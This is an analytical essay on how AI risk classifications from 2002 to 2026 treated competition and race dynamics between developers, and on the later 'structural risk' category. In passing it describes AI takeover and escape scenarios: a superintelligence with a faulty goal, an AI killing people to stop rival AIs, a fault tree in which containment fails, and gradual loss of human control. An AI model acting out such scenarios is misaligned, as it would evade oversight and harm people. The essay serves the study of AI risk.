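Before the crash, Uber's engineers had switched off an emergency brake, partly because they feared looking worse than their competitors. A list of AI dangers could include the crash under bad design or, if it had such a heading, under competition. Writers on AI risk drew up several such lists between 2002 and 2018.

Two cases make the classifications easier to compare. The first is a rushed release, in which a laboratory skips tests to beat a rival and a disaster results. The second is slow erosion. Bostrom and Alexander feared that unrestrained competition would gradually eliminate what people value, even if every system worked as intended.

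### Bostrom's four kinds of ending

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted threats to humanity's whole future by their outcome. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop much beyond their present abilities. In a shriek, they develop further but reach only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

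The first of the "whimpers" on Bostrom's list is "Our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development", an entry that also covers the race to colonise space that Hanson had modelled. Bostrom wanted long-term strategists to give this risk a lot of weight. The erosion might take a very long time, but choices made soon could start it, and he feared that nobody could stop it after that. An appendix sets out the argument in eleven steps and concludes that a singleton may be the only way to avoid this outcome.

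Bostrom's "shrieks" include a scenario with one winner. An upload improves itself until it far outstrips everyone else, then stops other people from uploading themselves, and the world comes to reflect its selfish preferences. Bostrom listed both rule by one and competition among many as existential risks, in separate categories.

Arms races also appear as causes of bangs. In the entry on deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, the bang he thought most likely, he described two evenly matched states that keep adding weapons until a crisis gives each a reason to strike first. In the entry on accidents, he pointed out that engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only for power stations, which could not destroy the planet, but states also built weapons with it, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a serious risk of accidental war. He thought military pressure could make nanotechnology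 dangerous in the same way, and noted that the line between accidental and deliberate harm can blur.

The same reasoning would explain a rushed release, but he did not apply it to AI. His entry on badly programmed superintelligence is about a mistake in the machine's goals, and no rival is hurrying its makers. For example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator. Later in the paper he argued for getting superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology.

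### Lists of what goes wrong with a machine

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky informally divided failed attempts to build a safe AI into technical and philosophical failures. An attempt fails technically when the AI does not work the way its makers think it does, and philosophically when it does what they intended but they intended the wrong thing. His example of a philosophical failure was that idealistic early communists, given the chance, might have built a machine to bring about communism.

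A rushed release would usually be a technical failure, whether its makers were hurried or careless. Slow erosion does not fit as either a technical failure or a mistaken aim, because every system does what its makers wanted and each maker's aim may be reasonable. Yudkowsky wrote a good deal about rival projects in the same chapter, but there he was asking who would reach powerful AI first and how many people would have to cooperate.

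*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, know the right objective but be unable to check the system against it often enough, or specify the right objective but train the system on too little data or poor data. The paper divides these into five research problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster or put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

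"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by technical problem and has no category for competition between developers. Suppose two firms sell cleaning robots, and one, afraid of losing a contract, ships a model it has barely tested near electrical sockets. If the robot starts a fire, the accident goes under safe exploration, the problem of how a machine can try things out without doing something disastrous. The paper leaves out competition because it addresses a different class of problem, though Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on economics, security and policy.

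Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015, though later writers usually date it to 2016) has no category for competition. It classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous in a grid of eight cells. The rows separate dangers that appear before deployment from those that appear after it. The columns give the cause, which may be someone's intent, a mistake, the environment, or changes the system makes to itself.

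Competition might have fit naturally in the environment column of Yampolskiy's classification, but he used that column for cases such as an AI that people extract from an alien signal or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a computer's memory. A rushed release would go under mistakes made before deployment. He thought AI deliberately designed to do harm was the most important danger and the hardest to defend against.

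He did mention rivalry in passing. He counted machines taking people's jobs as a mild danger, and thought an AI might kill people to stop them from developing competing AIs. In his conclusion he wrote that wars between AIs "may be extremely dangerous to humanity". He also observed that a group of AIs may become dangerous even if each is safe, which comes close to describing a harm that no single system causes. But he listed this among the ways a self-improving AI goes wrong after deployment.

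*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, uses the grid as the starting point for a classification by cause. Its compilers chose the grid because it was simple and comprehensive, and because the paper that presented it was the fifth most cited of those they had found, with 116 citations.

Gaps in such lists can have practical effects. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) proposes a method for making advanced AI safe that starts from existing lists of pathways to danger, including Yampolskiy's, and devises rules to close each pathway or make it less likely. Someone who used only Yampolskiy's grid would have no reason to write a rule about racing, although a rule for another danger might happen to help.

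### Remedies and fault trees

In a long survey published in a journal in 2015, Yampolskiy and Kaj Sotala grouped proposed responses to AI risk by where the safeguard acts: in society, in external restrictions on the machine, or in the machine's own design. They described competition as weakening safeguards. An owner who restricts an AI to answering questions may lose out to a rival whose AI acts on its own, just as a trader who approves every purchase by hand loses to programs that trade in fractions of a second.

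Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew heavily on that survey for their own list of remedies. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how separate failures combine to cause, for example, a nuclear accident. In the tree, a catastrophe happens only if six things are all true:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
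2. Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
3. Nothing contains it.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum mention a race between projects once, in the branch about safe goals. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI's goals are safe before anyone launches it, while others would shape its goals by training it as it grows. Doing without the proof allows an earlier launch, and Barrett and Baum give a race as one reason somebody might want that. They also list a competing team among possible saboteurs, alongside rogue employees and misguided governing bodies.

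A race could affect several of the six conditions at once, which matters when assigning probabilities to the tree. Suppose the other four conditions hold and developers are as likely to race as not. Containment and attempts to make the goals safe each fail 80% of the time in a race and 20% of the time without one. Each therefore fails half the time on average, and treating the two failures as independent gives a 25% risk of catastrophe. The correct figure is 34%, because both failures are likely in a race and unlikely without one.

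Barrett and Baum left the numbers for later work. Their diagrams allow one event to influence several others, and they draw research review boards this way, with a separate arrow to each kind of project. They could have drawn competition the same way but did not. They recognise that a review board in one country may be unable to reach projects in another and may miss secret ones.

On their account, hurrying leaves less time to make the AI safe, but it could also help because the AI would arrive while hardware was still slower, making the change more gradual. Eckersley and Sandberg make a similar argument about uploads.

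Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out the slow erosion of human control, because every path to catastrophe in it goes through one or more AIs that gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it to cause disaster. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote about gradual disempowerment in 2025, would have rejected that assumption.

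### Four works from 2018

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and twenty-four other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted attacks by whether they threaten digital, physical or political security. They explicitly excluded threats that come from the interaction of people without malicious aims, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, or conflicts that get out of control because autonomous weapons keep getting faster. They called these threats urgent but left them to others. The term "structural risk" for this kind of danger appeared about a year later.

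Later that year, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted several dozen AI catastrophes by how far the AI has developed when the catastrophe happens. The AI may not yet have started to improve itself, it may be escaping from human control, or it may already have taken over the world. One of their scenarios is conflict between rival AIs. Turchin had made an earlier map of AI failures in 2015, which Yampolskiy cited for his remark about wars between AIs. A race between developers is harder to place on this kind of list, because haste could lead to a catastrophe at any stage.

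Zwetsloot's July 2018 reading list, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, has "Race Dynamics" as one of its four main topics, along with arms control, lessons from other technologies, and government's relations with technology. Zwetsloot noted that the idea of an AI arms race was common enough to have its own Wikipedia page, but he found little research on it. He listed three papers directly about AI racing, including the 2013 model, and remarked that none went very deep.

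Most of the readings under that heading are therefore about other subjects, such as arms races between states and patent races between firms. Zwetsloot warned that these comparisons are imperfect because weapons cost money that a government could spend elsewhere, whereas investment in AI can pay for itself. He also included work on preventive war, because a state might attack a rival to stop it from developing a technology, and he called this a possible, if probably distant, source of AI risk. His heading names a subject to study within international security, so it is weaker evidence than an entry on a list of dangers.

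Dafoe (2018), in the research agenda *AI Governance*, gave competition the most prominence. His four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI are totalitarian rule that AI makes hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman AI whose values do not fully match ours, and "systematic value erosion from competition". In the last of these, everyone repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing what they ultimately care about and keeping up with their rivals. Someone who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of ten such choices would have about 60% left, though no single choice was drastic. Dafoe presented this as a danger that would remain even if humanity escaped the other three.

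Dafoe also included racing, and his abstract lists "an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values" as a risk in its own right. He thought misaligned AI was probably a much greater danger if laboratories and countries were racing, since safety work plausibly takes a lot of time and resources. In a section headed "Race Dynamics", he defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others and set out questions for researchers.

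He asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as in the public-information version of the 2013 model. He found this plausible, but he also cited a 2004 economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. If close races are worse, he reasoned, leading developers should arguably try to keep their methods from spreading.

Slow value erosion gets much less space in the agenda than racing. Racing has two sections, one on how races work and one on how to avoid or end them, while value erosion has a paragraph in the introduction and no heading in the table of contents.

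Dafoe described all four dangers as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible. Amodei and colleagues had applied the same idea in 2016 to a robot whose work harms the interests of people around it. Dafoe extended it to the firms and governments that develop AI, and he looked for solutions in norms, treaties and institutions.

### How general the omission was

The table puts the ten works in rough order of date.

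| Work | Sorted by | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | How humanity loses its future | Outcome (slow erosion); cause of wars and accidents |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Kind of mistake the makers make | Absent from the two kinds; scenario elsewhere in the chapter |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Where a safeguard acts | Aggravating condition |
| Yampolskiy | When and why an AI becomes dangerous | Absent from the grid; a few remarks in the text |
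| Amodei and colleagues | Where in the design process an error occurs | Absent |
| Barrett and Baum | Which failures combine to cause catastrophe | Aggravating condition |
| Brundage and colleagues | Kind of security under attack | Cause of danger, explicitly excluded |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | How far the AI has developed | Scenario |
| Zwetsloot | Topics in international security | Category, but of research |
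| Dafoe | Source of catastrophe | Category (slow erosion); aggravating condition (racing) |

Only Bostrom and Dafoe classified competition as a type of catastrophe, and both meant slow erosion. Nobody classified a race between developers that way, though Dafoe came close in his abstract. In most of the other works, the writers mention competition in the text but not in the headings, so they knew about it.

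The omission of rivalry matters most in Yampolskiy's grid, because he was classifying the ways AI becomes dangerous in general. Amodei and colleagues were listing engineering problems, and Brundage and colleagues were listing deliberate attacks, so neither group had to cover rivalry.

These ten works also represent fewer than ten independent opinions. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Amodei and Dafoe helped write the report on malicious use. Barrett, Baum and Turchin commented on a draft of Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and Yampolskiy and Sotala commented on a draft of Barrett and Baum's model.

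None of the works in this small group published between 2008 and 2017 gave competition a heading. Bostrom's 2002 list and Dafoe's 2018 list did include it, in the form of slow erosion.

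## Why competition had no category of its own, and what changed in 2019

Of the writers who did not give competition its own heading, only Amodei's group and Brundage's group said it was outside their subject. The others gave no reason, so most explanations for the gap are inferences by later readers. Five of these explanations can be checked against the texts.

### Five possible reasons

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the best-known explanation for why competition had no category of its own. They argued that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse look mainly at the last step before the harm, either a system that behaved unexpectedly or a person who abused it. If a chatbot gives somebody a recipe for a poison, people will ask who typed the question and why the filter failed, but they are less likely to ask whether the company released the chatbot a month early to beat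 a rival.

This explanation fits Amodei and colleagues, who defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Their definition covers a badly designed robot whether or not its makers were rushed. The explanation fits other lists less well. Barrett and Baum traced causes several steps back from a catastrophe but mentioned a race only in passing. Yampolskiy sorted dangers by cause and included a category for the environment, but he used it for causes such as cosmic rays, not competition.

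Another explanation is that writers who expected one project to win saw competition as temporary. No author gives this as a reason for leaving competition off a list of risks, but it fits Yudkowsky's work and Barrett and Baum's tree, where every catastrophe involves an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. It does not fit Bostrom or Hanson. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not, yet he listed slow erosion by competition among the existential risks. Hanson expected competition to continue and did not class it as a danger. Writers' views of life under competition seem to have mattered more than how long they expected it to last.

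The 2013 race model suggests a further reason, though this is also an inference. In that model, a race does harm only if the winner's AI fails, no matter how much the laboratories spend on beating each other. A reader would naturally list the AI disaster as the risk and the race as something that makes it more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still summarises the model in much this way, as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

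But the same model supports the opposite reading. A team with no rivals loses nothing by taking every precaution, so its risk of disaster is zero. When two bitter rivals race without knowing anyone's capability, and µ is 1, the risk is 50%, all of it due to competition. The dates also count against the first reading, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew up their lists years before the model appeared.

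The writers' training may also have mattered. Most were philosophers, computer scientists or economists, and few studied international politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, that people worried about accidents looked to engineers, and that social scientists outside economics had mostly been slow to study AI. They did not claim that this explained why competition had no category of its own.

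Still, the two people who gave races the most space in 2018 were Dafoe, a political scientist, and Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in the same field. They worked with the same Oxford centre, so they are not fully independent examples. Bostrom, a philosopher, had listed erosion by competition in 2002. Economists had been modelling patent races since about 1979, so there were existing models to draw on.

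The last explanation is that writers treated a race as a matter of strategy, something to manage, and so left it off their lists of dangers. A company may likewise list fire among its hazards and discuss its competitors in its business plan, though either could ruin it. Yudkowsky discussed rival projects when he was working out how many people a plan needed, and Bostrom discussed them in *Superintelligence* when he recommended collaboration. Neither gives this as the reason a race is missing from his list of dangers, so the explanation is an inference, but it fits more of the works than any other because they usually do discuss races, in a different chapter. It also explains why the gap was easy to overlook, since it could arise without anyone ignoring the subject.

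### The article of February 2019

In an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become "a prevailing approach in the field", citing introductory discussions and comments by scholars and journalists. This fairly describes the years just before the article, when Amodei's group had covered accidents and Brundage's had covered misuse. It does not describe Bostrom's 2002 list, which he sorted by how humanity's future ends.

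Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration came from the First World War. European armies in 1914 depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. It could not easily call up half its army as a precaution, and its neighbours could not wait to see what it intended. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain governments into a general war, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the example illustrates how harm can arise without an accident or misuse more than it proves that this happened in 1914.

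They then described two directions of influence. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For instance, if software makes missile launchers and submarines much easier to find, a government may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The war that followed might involve no AI weapons. They also mentioned monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy.

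In the other direction, existing pressures can affect how people build and use AI. Their example was the Uber crash, and the races that earlier writers had modelled are another.

The article also proposes a test of whether changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. People who think about misuse or accidents assume it would, either by changing a malicious person's motives or access or by making an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

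If they were right, remedies have to change many people's behaviour together. They recommended bringing in social scientists and historians and working on shared norms and institutions, with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as one precedent.

They called all this a structural "perspective" that should complement the other two, and did not propose a third category. The idea came from within the same research community. The Future of Humanity Institute supported the work, and the colleagues they thank include Brundage, whose report a year earlier had set races aside. The article does not mention the slow erosion of values that Dafoe had listed in 2018 as a possible catastrophe.

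### Changing one agent

To apply this test to the 2013 race model, suppose all teams are bitter rivals, nobody knows any team's capability, and µ is 1. If one team departs from the equilibrium while the others carry on as before, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Teams | All at equilibrium | One team takes every precaution | One team takes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 94% |
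| 5 | 80% | 80% | 88% |

A single careful team hardly helps, because a less careful team usually wins and builds the AI. With five teams, the careful team's chance of winning is less than one in ten thousand. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this in mind. But a single reckless team does a lot of harm, especially when it has only one rival, so the behaviour of individual developers still matters.

The result changes if the others can respond. If one of two teams commits to total safety and its rival knows this, the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk falls to 12%. The committed team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because it wins less often but its AI never fails. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that one country's decision to race affects how likely another is to do so. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that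 its choice makes no difference, at least if its rivals can see the choice and believe it.

There is a little evidence about real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether players responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Replacing a bold player with a cautious one might therefore do less good than preventing anyone from falling far behind.

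Hanson's upload economy meets the test more clearly. Uploads whose copies double every month soon make up half the population, even if only one upload in a thousand is willing to copy itself. If ten uploads are doing this and one stops because it decides copying is wrong, the other nine reach that point only about five days later. A single refusal matters more when very few people can do a job. In the contract lawyer example, if the least demanding upload had refused to make copies, the wage would have fallen to $30,000 instead of $10,000. Hanson assumed that plenty of uploads would be willing, so one refusal would make little difference.

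The race ends with an AI that fails, so it fits in a category for accidents. But in the upload economy, every copy does the work it agreed to do and nothing fails. If the result is bad, neither accident nor misuse describes it, and people who agree with Hanson would deny that it is bad.

### Competition as a heading

Structural risk began as a perspective but soon became a category. The legal paper *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks as the kinds of risk that organisations have to manage, and cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks.

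In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made races one of four categories of risk. The others are malicious use, organisational risks (accidents caused by poor safety practices) and rogue AIs. They labelled races the "environmental/structural" cause and cited Yampolskiy's taxonomy, finally placing races in a category similar to his environment column.

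Their chapter covers both cases that older lists had trouble with. Their example of a rushed release is the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to bring to market in only 25 months and which reached customers with a dangerously placed fuel tank. For slow erosion, they describe firms and armies that hand decisions to AI one at a time because their rivals have done so, until people can no longer take back control.

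They also explain why a government might knowingly take part. Its leaders may think that automating their weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. If they see defeat as the end of their own world, they may prefer the 10% risk. Replacing one such leader with a more cautious one might only change which country loses.

Their own examples show the scheme's weakness. They call the four headings "proximate causes", yet in one story a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and somebody with bad intentions uses it. The race is the most distant cause in that story, and the nearest is malicious use. Suppose six of ten imagined catastrophes begin with a race. A list sorted by the last step attributes none of them to races, while a list sorted by the first step attributes six. Counting both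 the races and the last steps gives sixteen entries for ten catastrophes.

Having a separate category for competition matters when people rate risks by category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years, assuming no new measures against them. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

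Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. An expert who pictures a company rushing out a dangerous model could therefore count the same disaster under both headings, so the two percentages can't be added together. The figures do show that experts no longer regard competition as a side issue. Experts were also fairly hopeful about it, since competition was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% in a scenario with practical safeguards.

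The most official classification, by contrast, does not give competition its own risk category. It comes from an international group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that writes a regular assessment for governments. The preliminary version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. A race fits that definition well. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

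*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept those three categories and gave races no heading among them. Competition appears in the chapter on managing risks, under market failures, as a pressure that may lead companies and countries to put speed before safety. The systemic risks in this edition are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. One of the report's writers, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* a year earlier, so at least one of them knew the argument that competition can slowly take control away from people. The group seems to have classed competition as an obstacle to safety, as many earlier writers did.

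### Does it need a separate box?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives a reason for the choice Bengio's group made. It treats competitive pressure as often working through other mechanisms, such as weaker testing or earlier release, rather than as a separate event that starts a disaster. An analyst has to show that competition had those effects in the case at hand, which prevents a race from being blamed for an accident just because the company had competitors.

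In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thought "accident" made a disaster sound unforeseeable, although developers would have known the danger, and "misuse" suggested a villain who wanted to destroy the world. He added that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of race dynamics and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

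Krueger is right about Yudkowsky, whose imagined rivals are sometimes only hours apart. But if most of the danger is structural, a "structural" category would include nearly every risk and do little to distinguish between them. Krueger's argument works better as a reason to ask about incentives in every case.

Some readers of Krueger's post defended the word "accident". One pointed out that engineers use it for obvious dangers that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah observed that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused people, because it suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

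The new category's vague borders troubled even people who liked the idea. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) took seriously Zwetsloot and Dafoe's word "perspective". Any risk can be looked at from a structural point of view, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can sensibly ask how much a particular danger would shrink if developers had different incentives. Uber's engineers were partly careless and partly under pressure, and there is no rule for how much pressure turns an accident into a structural risk.

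Clarke later went further, writing in a comment that he had come to think the categories mostly added confusion. He thought it was enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian tried to divide the category more finely. He separated harms that begin with social pressures, harms that begin with an AI system, and feedback loops in which each feeds the other. In one such loop, American limits on selling advanced chips to China encouraged smuggling and a Chinese effort to make its own chips, which added to the distrust behind the limits. Kilian acknowledged that sorting cases this way is a chicken-and-egg problem, as his own examples show. He uses a company that releases an untested model because of a race to illustrate social pressures, but races in general to illustrate feedback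 loops. He concluded that structure is easier to describe as a perspective.

These objections are strongest for the rushed release, which already counts as an accident. They are weaker for a few cases that no other category fits. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes, who had defended the word "accident", described a war between two countries that each use powerful AI. Both systems do what their generals want, which is to win, and between them they kill everyone. Neither AI malfunctioned, and Byrnes did not think either side had necessarily misused it.

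Clarke and Whittlestone gave a slower example, in which competent people without bad intentions hand control to AI systems step by step because they cannot otherwise keep up with their rivals. A list of risks without a heading for competition can still include this loss of control, as the list by Bengio's group does when it discusses human autonomy. But a reader who wants to prevent it would have to look in another chapter to learn that a less careful developer might replace a more careful one.
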